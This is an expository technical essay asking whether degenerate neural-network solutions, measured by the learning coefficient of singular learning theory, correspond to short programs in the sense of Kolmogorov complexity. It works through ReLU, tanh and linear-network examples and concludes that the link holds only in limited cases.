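# Whether degenerate neural network solutions correspond to short programs

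## What degeneracy and program length measure

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights to fit the network's predictions to data, and the loss measures the remaining error. Many weight settings usually reach almost the same loss. A solution is degenerate when some changes to its weights leave the loss unchanged, or change it more slowly than quadratically.

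Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe and his students, measures degeneracy by the learning coefficient, λ. Algorithmic information theory measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that performs a given task. People often conflate the two measures. For example, *Patterning* (2026) describes Bayesian inference as a preference for simpler solutions and measures simplicity by the learning coefficient, so a reader can easily take "simpler" to mean "shorter to program".

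Two arguments suggest that degenerate solutions correspond to short programs. A network whose weights tolerate heavy rounding can be written in few digits, which already makes it a fairly short program. Conversely, a computation with few working parts should leave much of the network idle, and idle weights can take any value. Whether either argument is correct depends on exactly what degeneracy and program length measure.

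### Counting the weights that do almost as well

Write L(w) for the expected loss at weights w, averaged over the whole distribution of data and not just one training set. Write ΔL(w) for the excess loss, the amount by which L(w) exceeds its lowest value. Now take a solution w* and a small ball around it in which no setting does better, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose excess loss is below ε. Watanabe showed that for analytic losses (roughly, those that equal their own Taylor series) this volume obeys a law as ε goes to zero:

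V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient (a positive rational number), and m is the multiplicity (a whole number, usually 1). With a lower λ, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so more settings meet a tight tolerance.

Four small losses show how the law works. Let every parameter run from −1 to 1.

If ΔL = w1² + w2², the parameter settings with ΔL < ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. This is the usual case in classical statistics. When all d parameters matter, the region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

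If we drop one term, so that ΔL = w1², then w2 has no effect and the disc becomes a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full length of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each parameter that has no effect lowers λ by 1/2. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who has co-authored much of the recent work on the subject, applies the same count to a larger example, in which a loss in ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares has λ = 8/2 = 4.

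So far 2λ has equaled the number of parameters in use, but this fails for a single parameter with ΔL = w1⁴. Only w1 = 0 is perfect, so there is no free direction, but the loss rises so slowly that it stays within ε of its minimum for every setting within ε^(1/4) of zero. That interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and 2λ = 1/2. Counting the directions in which the loss has a positive second derivative at w1 = 0 would give zero. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial whose title uses another name for λ, the real log canonical threshold, rejects such a count because it assigns zero effective parameters to a model that does depend on its parameters.

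The last loss is ΔL = w1²w2². Either weight can vary freely while the other is zero, but moving both away from zero raises the loss. The settings with zero loss therefore form a cross, and those with loss below ε form a thickened cross that widens towards its centre. Its area is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, so λ = 1/2, as for the strip, and m = 2.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines λ and m in another way, which allows a quick check. The average of ΔL(w)^z over the parameter space is a function of z that blows up at certain negative values. The value nearest zero is −λ, and m is the order of the blow-up there. For w1²w2² the average is 1/(2z+1)², which blows up to second order at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

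| Excess loss | λ | m | Share of settings below ε = 0.0001 | Extra bits to halve ε from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 1 |
| w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 |
| w1⁴, one parameter | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 0.25 |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.41 |

When the loss is a product of even powers, the highest power determines λ. For w1²w2⁴, the two factors give 1/2 and 1/4, and λ is the smaller value; m is the number of factors that give that value. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a change of variables can bring any analytic loss into such a product form near a minimum, though the calculation must then account for how the change stretches volume. Finding the right variables is hard, and Murfet recalls in AXRP that computing exact values used to take the work of about one PhD student per model.

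Degeneracy also differs from flatness. It changes how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance falls, whereas flatness changes only the constant c. For example, if ΔL = w1²/100 + w2², the disc becomes an ellipse with ten times the area at every small tolerance, but the exponent stays the same.

### What λ costs in bits

The last column of the table uses the measure of complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). *The Local Learning Coefficient* measures a solution's complexity by the number of bits needed to single out the good settings within the ball, which is log₂(ball volume / V(ε)). If m = 1, halving the tolerance reduces V(ε) by a factor of 2^λ, so the complexity rises by λ bits. That is one bit per halving for the disc and one bit for every two halvings for the strip. The flat ellipse saves a fixed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so curvature matters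 less as the tolerance tightens and the total number of bits grows.

The same exponent governs how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among solutions. Such a learner starts from a prior distribution over weights and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that the setting gave to the data. The result is the posterior distribution. Let Z_n be the probability that the model as a whole, averaged over the prior, gives to n data points. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, and Watanabe's formula for it is

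F_n = n · L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

where L_n is the average loss on the n samples, w₀ is a best setting, and the logarithms are natural. A rough argument explains the middle terms. With n samples one cannot tell apart settings whose excess loss is well below 1/n, so the settings still in contention fill a volume of about V(1/n). Minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant.

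In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the formula to the neighbourhoods of two equally correct solutions. The loss terms cancel, and the ratio of posterior masses grows like n, the number of samples, raised to the difference between the two λ values. If one solution has λ = 10 and the other λ = 12, then after a thousand samples the posterior mass near the first, more degenerate solution is about a million times larger, ignoring constants. They warn that lower-order terms, such as these constants, may be significant when the solutions are programs, and they treat λ as a starting point for the theory.

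A less accurate solution can also hold the larger share of the posterior until n is large enough. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.001 per sample and its λ is lower by 2. Relative to the more accurate solution, the higher loss lowers its log posterior by 0.001n and the lower λ raises it by 2 log n. Considering only these two terms, it holds the larger share until n reaches nearly 20,000, after which the more accurate solution does.

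The theorem concerns this idealised Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. On the AXRP podcast, Murfet calls the relation between the two very tricky and does not expect an answer soon. An argument that uses low λ to predict what training will find must also establish how the two are related.

### One solution at a time

The exponent in a ball around a single solution is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau and colleagues made explicit. Watanabe's original, global coefficient is the exponent for the whole parameter space, and it equals the smallest LLC among the perfect settings. For example, the one-parameter loss ΔL = (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ is approximately quadratic near w = −1, where the LLC is 1/2, and approximately quartic near w = 1, where the LLC is 1/4. The global coefficient is 1/4 because at small ε nearly all the good settings lie near w = 1.

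Both coefficients depend on the data as well as the weights. Suppose a model predicts w1x1 + w2x2. If both inputs vary independently in the data, an error in either weight raises the loss and λ = 1. If x2 is zero in every example, w2 has no effect on the loss and λ drops to 1/2, although the weights and the function they compute are the same as before. λ also depends on the correct outputs. Suppose the model instead predicts w1w2²x. If the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is proportional to w1²w2⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the correct output is x/2, the weights that fit perfectly form smooth curves and λ = 1/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with regular models, in which every parameter always matters and the leading term is d/2 whatever the data.

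For a real network nobody can compute V(ε) directly, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They let the weights jitter around w* and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimator of Lau and colleagues is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n over the sampled weights − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Lau and colleagues sample from a version of the posterior softened by β, with a penalty on distance from w*. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which combines ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data with a pull back towards w* and random noise. One can check the formula on the small losses above. Without the penalty, each squared term adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so d squares give an estimate of d/2. A fourth power adds 1/(4nβ) and gives an estimate of 1/4.

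The estimates are accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact values. But those networks are plain products of matrices, and Murfet says on AXRP that they are in important ways less degenerate than networks with nonlinearities. Language models have no exact values to compare the estimates with. Murfet trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute level, which he thinks is probably wrong.

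Urdshals and colleagues found an indirect check. The volume law suggests that a network with d weights needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the increase in loss from rounding to at most ε. For Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept this increase within 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, that number rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). They say the main weaknesses are that the LLC estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. The result is good evidence that the LLC tracks how precisely the weights must be specified, but it doesn't establish how long a program for the function must be, because a program doesn't have to use the weights.

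### The shortest program

Program length depends on the programming language. The standard choice is a fixed universal Turing machine U, which can run any other Turing machine given a description of it. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print the string and stop. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for each input.

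A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, and the first million digits of π also have low complexity. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The choice of U changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. If V is another universal machine, some fixed program makes V simulate U, and putting this translator in front of any program for U gives a program for V with the same output. The same works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator. But this constant can be large, because one can build a universal machine that prints any chosen string in response to a single bit. The complexity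 of one small function therefore tells us little, but how complexity grows along a family of functions is informative.

K is also uncomputable. Any program that produces the object gives an upper bound, but no general procedure can confirm that it is the shortest, because we can't always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever stop. Lower bounds usually come from counting arguments, which apply to most members of a family but don't identify which ones.

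The Solomonoff distribution, after Ray Solomonoff, turns program length into probability. Feed U a stream of random bits and ask how likely its output is to begin with the string z. The answer is

M(z) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with z

where ℓ(p) is the length of p, counting only the bits that U has read by the time it finishes writing z. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program about a thousandth of that. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes the formula as a statement of Occam's razor, because shorter programs count for more, and adds that M, though uncomputable, allows ever better computable approximations. Since the shortest program is one term of the sum, −log₂ M(z) is at most K(z) plus a constant. It can be smaller than K(z) for some strings, because a crowd of longer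 programs can add up: a thousand twenty-bit programs weigh about as much as one ten-bit program.

Singular learning theory uses a similar sum. M adds up every program that produces the data, and Z_n adds up every weight setting in proportion to how well it predicts the data. In both, an explanation counts for more when there are many ways to write it. Troiani and Murfet start from this pair, which they call two notions of simplicity, and note that the two at first seem unrelated because one is a sum over discrete programs and the other is an integral over a continuous space.

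### Three versions of the claim

K is defined for a function, while the LLC is defined for a particular weight setting and data distribution, and two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. This is a main theme of Murfet and Troiani's work on Turing machines, where two algorithms with identical outputs can sit in differently shaped parts of the loss surface. Since K is a minimum over programs, it is natural to compare it with the lowest LLC among the weight settings that compute the function.

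With that settled, "degenerate solutions are simple programs" can mean at least three things.

- **A short program guarantees a low λ.** If K is small, then some weight setting that computes the function has an LLC below a bound that depends on K and not on the size of the network.
- **A low λ guarantees a short program.** If some solution has a small LLC, then the function it computes has a K below a bound that depends on λ.
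- **The two agree up to a constant factor.** There is one number c such that, for every function in the family, λ lies between K/c and cK.

Agreement up to a constant factor would imply both guarantees, but each guarantee can hold without the other. The guarantee from K to λ fails if, across some family of functions, program length stays bounded while the lowest λ grows without limit. The guarantee from λ to K fails if λ stays bounded while program length grows without limit. These tests need a family of functions because, for a single function, any two positive numbers agree up to some factor. A correlation between λ and K across a set of trained networks would be weaker than either guarantee or agreement up to a constant factor, though it might be all a practitioner needs.

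*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) contains the published argument closest to the guarantee from K to λ, a sketch of how the length of a Turing machine's code is related to λ. It measures complexity as the number of states times the number of symbols in the smallest machine that solves the task, which is coarser than counting bits. Arguments of this kind depend largely on unused parameters.

K and λ also have different units. K is a fixed number of bits, while λ is a rate that becomes bits only when multiplied by the logarithm of either the number of samples n or the inverse tolerance 1/ε. A solution with λ = 10 takes about 100 bits at a thousand samples, 200 at a million and 300 at a billion, so whether it counts as longer than a 100-bit program depends on n. Troiani and Murfet prove a bound on code lengths for data in which the description of the model goes into a constant and λ multiplies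 log n. Comparing K and λ requires fixing n or ε in advance, or letting the task grow and checking whether they grow at the same rate. Even then, a change in the inputs can change λ, as it did when x2 was always zero, without changing the K of the function.

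## Unused bits in a program and unused units in a network

The counting argument about idle weights has a close counterpart for programs. A short program uses only some of the bits in a long code. If the remaining bits can take any value, many different codes run the same program.

### Padding a short program

Some universal machines read their programs from left to right, one bit at a time. If the shortest program for a task on such a machine has k bits, every longer string that starts with those bits also performs the task, because the machine never reads the rest. A string of length l has l − k unread bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so at least 2^(l−k) strings of length l perform the task.

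If k = 20 and l = 100, that is 2^80 strings out of 2^100, or about one in a million. The share is 2^(−k) whatever the total length. A task whose shortest program has 30 bits has a guaranteed share about a thousand times smaller. These shares are minimums, since programs that work in some other way add to them. The weights in the Solomonoff distribution come from the same count, which also leads to bounds on the prediction errors of a learner that averages over programs.

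The argument depends on the machine not executing the padding. If the machine executed every bit, the last 80 bits could undo what the first 20 did, and a program would need extra bits to mark where it ends.

### Weights that cost nothing

A weight that can vary without changing the loss is the network's counterpart of a padding bit. Such a weight lowers λ by 1/2, as w2 did for the strip. When the excess loss is a sum of squares, 2λ is the number of squares, and *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls this the number of effective parameters.

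At a tolerance of ε = 2^(−20), each effective weight takes about ten bits to specify and a free weight takes none. A network with 30 weights, six of them effective, therefore uses 60 of its 300 bits. The share of good settings is 2^(−60), up to a constant factor, compared with 2^(−20) for the padded program. The network's bit count grows as the tolerance tightens, unlike the program's.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many weights in a network take no part in its computation, which makes the computation harder to reverse-engineer.

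### Ten units where three would do

A small network shows how far counting goes. It has one input x and ten hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight b, adds a bias c, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of the ten results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight a:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(b₁x + c₁) + … + a₁₀·ReLU(b₁₀x + c₁₀)

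The task is to fit a triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Three units are enough: ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). The inputs in the data range from −1 to 3, and the loss is squared error.

The network has 30 weights, counting biases, so the crudest bound is λ ≤ 15. Setting the outgoing weight a to zero in each of the seven spare units gives a better bound. The b and c of a spare unit can then vary freely, but a must stay at zero, because otherwise the unit would add an unwanted kink to the output. Only the nine weights in the active units and the seven outgoing weights of the spare units matter, 16 in all, so λ ≤ 8.

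A spare unit can also output zero on all the data. If b = 1 and c = −5, for example, the unit computes ReLU(x − 5), which is zero for every input up to 5, and no input in the data exceeds 3. The output stays zero on the data under small changes to b and c, and a can take any value because it multiplies zero, so all three weights are free. If all seven spare units are like this, only the nine active weights matter and λ ≤ 4.5.

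Even this count is too high. Doubling b and c doubles a ReLU unit's output, and halving a cancels the change. Each active unit therefore has one free direction, so we can subtract 1/2 per unit. With three active units, the count falls from 4.5 to 3.

| Seven spare units | Weights that matter | Bound on λ | Bound after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Outgoing weight zero | 16 | 8 | 6.5 |
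| Silent on all the data | 9 | 4.5 | 3 |

(In the top row all ten units can rescale, so the reduction is 5. A spare unit with a = 0 gains nothing from rescaling, because its b and c are free already.)

For the bump, 3 is also the lowest λ that any setting can reach. Each of the three kinks has a position and a change of slope, and altering either changes the output to first order. The network therefore has six effective parameters, however many units it contains. Adding a thousand silent units would leave the lowest λ at 3, just as further padding leaves a 20-bit program's share at one in a million.

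Swapping two units also preserves the function, but it takes the weights to a separate copy of the solution and creates no free direction. The 10! orderings of ten distinct units are worth at most about 22 bits at any tolerance, a fixed amount that does not affect λ. Whether other continuous symmetries exist depends on the weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, note that some networks have only permutations and rescalings while others have additional, hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, consider networks whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide. They prove that, at the least redundant settings, the number of independent ways to change the function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, so the only free directions there are one rescaling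 per hidden unit.

In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) prove a version of the count for deep networks. They suppose that a smaller network generates the data and the larger one is at least as wide in every layer. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, whatever the width and depth of the larger one. Their construction gives spare units negative biases so they always output zero. It gives units in surplus layers positive biases so they always pass their input on, and the last layer corrects for the shift these biases add.

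If the inputs are unbounded, a unit in the first hidden layer with a nonzero incoming weight will fire on some of them. The bound then has an extra 1/2 for each outgoing weight of a spare unit in that layer. For the ten-unit network, the theorem gives 8.5 in general and 5 for bounded inputs. These are the 8 and 4.5 above plus 1/2 for an output bias, which the theorem's networks have and the example lacks. The theorem bounds the free energy directly because Watanabe's formula assumes an analytic loss and ReLU has a corner at zero.

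### Copies, and units that never fall silent

A ReLU unit can output zero for every input across a whole region of weight space. A tanh unit, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, does so only if its incoming weight and bias are both zero, and the slightest change to either makes its output nonzero for some inputs. So a spare tanh unit always interferes a little, and how hard it is to keep the unit harmless depends on how the interference cancels.

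A spare unit is harmless if it copies another unit. Suppose two tanh units have the same incoming weight, and their outgoing weights add up to the total required by the function. The network can divide this total between them in any proportion, which gives one free direction. If the two incoming weights move apart while their weighted average stays the same, the output changes only to second order, so the loss rises as the fourth power of the difference between them. The copy therefore adds 1/4 to λ, whereas a count of weights would add 1/2. With ReLU units, the same change affects the output only in the narrow gap between two kinks, so the loss rises as the cube of the difference and the copy adds 1/3.

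Several spare units together are cheaper still, because they can cancel each other's effects. Consider tanh networks with one input, one output and no biases, and let two spare units have all their weights near zero. Since tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3, together they add

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x − (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³/3

to the output. If the terms in the first bracket cancel, only the much smaller cubic part remains. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, gives a formula for the exact cost of any number of spare units of this kind. For s spare tanh units it becomes

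(k² + k + s) / (4k + 2), where k is the largest whole number with k² ≤ s

Two spare units cost 2/3, where counting outgoing weights would give 1. Seven cost 1.3, where counting would give 3.5.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, explains such numbers with a shopping rule. Each spare unit provides one coin, and half the number of items the coins buy is the spare units' contribution to the learning coefficient. The items are priced at 1, 3, 5 and so on, the powers in the Taylor series of tanh, with one item at each price. Seven coins buy the items at 1 and 3 and three-fifths of the item at 5, for a total of 2.6 items and a contribution of 1.3. If the spare units instead have the same incoming weight as an active unit and no outgoing weight, the prices are 2, 3, 4 and so on. Seven coins then buy 2.5 items, and the contribution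 is 1.25.

A ten-unit tanh network of this kind that needs three units therefore has λ = 3 + 1.25 = 4.25. Counting weights gives 6.5, which is half the total of six active weights and seven outgoing weights from the unused units. Kurumadani's rule gives upper bounds in general, but for tanh networks with one input it agrees with Aoyagi's exact values.

Cancellation limits how much spare units add to λ in these networks, but it doesn't eliminate the increase. The minimum increase from s spare units is roughly √s/2, so a hundred units add at least about 5 and ten thousand add at least about 50. The function and its shortest program stay the same, yet the lowest λ grows without limit as the network widens. So for these tanh networks, a short program doesn't guarantee a low λ at every network size. With ReLU units and bounded inputs, the lowest λ stays the same however wide the network becomes.

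### The fewest units that compute the same function

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies spare units without reference to a loss function. He calls a setting of the weights losslessly compressible if a network with fewer hidden units computes exactly the same function. The rank of a setting is the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute its function. For networks with no nonlinearity, this is the rank of a matrix. Like Kolmogorov complexity, rank measures the smallest description of a function, but the only descriptions allowed are networks with one hidden layer.

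For tanh networks with biases, a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992 lists every way in which a setting can be compressible:

- A unit has outgoing weight zero, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has incoming weight zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and bias, so one unit can replace them.
- Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. One unit can replace these too, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

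The five-unit network 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1) − tanh(−x − 1) + 4·tanh(0.5) + 0·tanh(7x) has rank 1, because the first three terms merge into 6·tanh(x + 1), the fourth is a constant of about 1.85, and the fifth is zero. Farrugia-Roberts turns these steps into an algorithm that sorts the units by incoming weight and bias, merges those that match, and discards any whose outgoing weights then sum to zero. For h units, the algorithm takes time of order h log h, so rank is quick to compute, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

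A trained network will almost never be exactly compressible, because compressible settings have zero volume. In a companion paper, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts notes that for almost every setting, the only equivalent settings with the same number of units come from swapping units or flipping their signs. But V(ε), the volume that defines λ, also includes settings that are only close to a compressible one. So the more useful quantity is his proximate rank, the lowest rank among all settings in which no weight differs from the original by more than a given radius.

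Proximate rank is hard to compute. Each hidden unit can be represented as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. A group of units can merge after small adjustments if one small square covers all their points, so computing proximate rank involves covering a set of points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to encode any problem in Boolean logic as such a set of points. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is therefore NP-complete, which means no fast method works in every case unless P = NP.

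Farrugia-Roberts warns against reading too much into this result, since the proof relies on contrived networks and the problem may be easy for real ones. A simple greedy method already gives an upper bound on the proximate rank in time of order h². There is also some evidence that trained networks come close to being compressible. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study in which Casper and colleagues found many units with weak or correlated outputs, and could remove or merge them with little effect on performance. But a network can be approximately compressible without having a low proximate rank, because very different weights sometimes compute similar functions.

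### Unused on which inputs?

Rank requires the smaller network to agree with the original on every input, whereas λ depends only on inputs that occur in the data. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) deletes a ReLU unit before computing λ if it outputs zero on all the data for every parameter setting near the solution. In Aoyagi's example, a unit computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) and neither input is ever negative, so the unit always outputs zero. If x₁ and x₂ could both be −1, the unit would output 1 there and could not be removed.

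The same applies to the bump. If the silent unit ReLU(x − 5) has an outgoing weight of 40, nothing changes on the data, but at x = 6 the network outputs 40, where the bump is 0. All seven spare units can have kinks beyond the data, each with an arbitrary position and slope. Those fourteen numbers take 224 bits at 16 bits each, and a program that reproduces the network on every input must generally include them. Adding more silent units can make that program arbitrarily long while λ stays at 3. A low λ therefore can't guarantee a short program for everything the network computes. At best it could guarantee one for the function on inputs like those in the data.

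A silent unit is like a branch of a program that runs only when x is greater than 5. If the data never trigger the branch, no test on the data can reveal what it contains. Padding bits are different, because the machine never reads them on any input.

The count also starts from the number of units a function needs, which can be far larger than the length of its program. Consider a regular zigzag with N corners. A program can draw it with a short loop, using about log₂ N bits to specify N, plus a constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each corner adds two effective parameters, so λ is at least N. For a million corners, the program needs about 20 bits beyond the loop, while λ is at least a million. Deeper networks need far fewer units because they can reuse them by folding the line repeatedly. So whether a short program gives a low λ depends on how compactly the architecture can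 express the program's loops.

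## Low-rank matrices and networks made of separate modules

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity is a product of two matrices. It can compute only linear functions, but its λ has an exact formula, so we can compare λ with program length without relying on bounds or sampling.

Exact learning coefficients are known for a few other models. Aoyagi lists restricted Boltzmann machines and several tree-shaped statistical models, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for polynomials in two parameters. Lau and colleagues consider linear networks the most realistic setting in which theoretical values are available.

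### The formula for two matrices

A network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs can compute y = BAx, where the H × M matrix A holds the hidden units' incoming weights and the N × H matrix B holds their outgoing ones. Statisticians call this model reduced rank regression, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of BA. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector. Suppose a matrix of rank r generates the data, with added noise, and the inputs vary in every direction.

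Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, derived λ and m for this model. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, tabulate the result as five cases. The cases are easier to follow if we separate what the target uses from what it leaves over. Let a = M − r, b = N − r and s = H − r be the leftover inputs, outputs and hidden units. The formula then becomes

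λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + S

where S depends only on a, b and s:

- If one of the three is at least as large as the other two together, S is half the product of the other two.
- Otherwise S = (2ab + 2as + 2bs − a² − b² − s²)/8, plus 1/8 if a + b + s is odd.

The multiplicity m is 2 when the extra 1/8 applies and 1 otherwise.

The first term is half the number of independent parameters in a rank-r matrix. For example, a rank-one 100 × 100 matrix is a column of 100 numbers times a row of 100 numbers. It has 199 independent parameters rather than 200, because doubling the column and halving the row leaves the matrix unchanged.

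S measures how tightly the weights must be constrained to keep the leftover part of the network from affecting the output. The leftover incoming and outgoing weights form two smaller matrices whose product must be zero. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero imposes bs constraints, and setting all the incoming weights to zero imposes as. Dividing the s spare hidden directions between the two matrices often takes fewer constraints. The incoming weights then feed only j of these directions, and the outgoing weights are zero on those j. This imposes a(s − j) + bj constraints, but any j-dimensional subspace will do, which reduces the net number by j(s − j). If a = b = s = 2, setting one matrix to zero takes four constraints, whereas j = 1 takes three.

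Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) show in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that, for linear networks of any depth, λ is half the codimension of the set of perfect settings. The codimension is the number of independent constraints that define the largest part of the set, so each constraint adds 1/2 to λ. For other losses, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. The loss w⁴, for example, has one constraint but a λ of 1/4. Because λ equals this bound in linear networks, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe them as "mildly singular".

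The smallest interesting example has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs.

| True rank | First term | S | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At rank 1, one incoming and one outgoing weight remain, and their product must be zero. This gives the loss w1²w2², whose zeros form a cross, and explains why m = 2. At rank 2, no such weights remain, and the four entries of the matrix product give four constraints.

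The formula gives the lowest λ among the settings that fit perfectly, but some of those settings have a higher λ. The 2 × 2 network can compute zero with A set to zero and B invertible. All four entries of A must then stay at zero, so the LLC is 2. The network can also compute zero if both matrices have rank one and B sends the output of A to zero. The LLC is then 3/2, so this solution is more degenerate than the one that switches off a whole layer.

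The saving depends on positive and negative terms cancelling. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi and Watanabe, 2016) studies the same product with weights that can't be negative. Without cancellation, the network computes zero only if every hidden unit has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights at zero. This raises the value for the 2 × 2 network from 3/2 to 2, although the function is the same.

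Products of this kind also occur inside transformers. An attention head compares tokens using two weight matrices, called query and key, and only their product affects the result. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More et al., 2026) proves that the same formula gives the LLC of an attention model in which only these two matrices are trainable. The paper computes the LLC at settings where the unused columns of both matrices are zero. The proof assumes that the inputs vary enough for every small change in the product to alter the attention pattern, an assumption one has to check for each dataset.

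### The identity and a random rank-one matrix

The next example compares two targets for a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs. The values of λ below are calculations from the published formula, not published results. Aoyagi's later formula for deeper networks gives the same two values.

The first target is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. A program that copies its input takes only a few dozen bits in a reasonable language. The matrix has full rank, 100, so λ = 100 × 100/2 = 5,000.

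The second target is a rank-one matrix made from two random vectors of 100 entries each. At 8 bits per entry, the vectors take 1,600 bits, and by a counting argument almost no such pair has a much shorter description. The first term of the formula is 199/2 = 99.5. With a = b = s = 99, S is 3,675.5, so λ = 99.5 + 3,675.5 = 3,775.

The identity therefore has a far shorter program but a λ about a third higher. A program can generate all 10,000 entries of the identity from one rule, but in the network each entry is a separate constraint on the weights. The fact that every entry is zero or one doesn't affect λ, because the formula includes the target's rank but not its individual entries. A random 100 × 100 matrix therefore also has λ = 5,000, although describing it takes about 80,000 bits.

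| Target | Program length in bits | λ, 100 hidden units | λ, fewest hidden units | λ, 200 hidden units | λ, 100 matrices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a few dozen | 3,750 | 0 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| Random rank-one | 1,600 | 3,775 | 99.5 | 5,000 | 2,574.5 |
| Identity | a few dozen | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Random full-rank | 80,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 100 hidden units, every possible target has a λ between 3,750 and 5,000. The rank-one matrix needs only one hidden unit, and nearly all of its λ comes from the other 99. Removing those 99 lowers its λ to 99.5, which widens the gap. If we instead increase the number of hidden units to 200, the gap disappears, because the network can adjust every entry of the product separately. Every target then has λ = 5,000, so we can't learn anything about the function from λ.

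The last column uses Aoyagi's extension to any number of matrices. The first term stays the same, and the second depends on the layers with the fewest leftover units. If any layer has exactly r units, the second term is zero. Biases add half the number of outputs to λ, which is 50 here for every target. Lau and colleagues calculated λ for random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that it fell with depth, even as the number of weights grew. For the zero target with every layer d units wide, λ levels off at d(d + 1)/4 once there are about d matrices, according to Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula. Depth doesn't lower λ for the identity, because a full-rank target leaves no leftover units at any depth.

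These differences affect how much data a Bayesian learner needs. Hayashi and Watanabe note that its expected excess loss on new data approaches λ/n when the model can represent the truth. After 100,000 samples, that is about 0.05 for the identity and 0.038 for the random rank-one matrix, so the learner needs more data to learn to copy its input than to learn a matrix built from random numbers.

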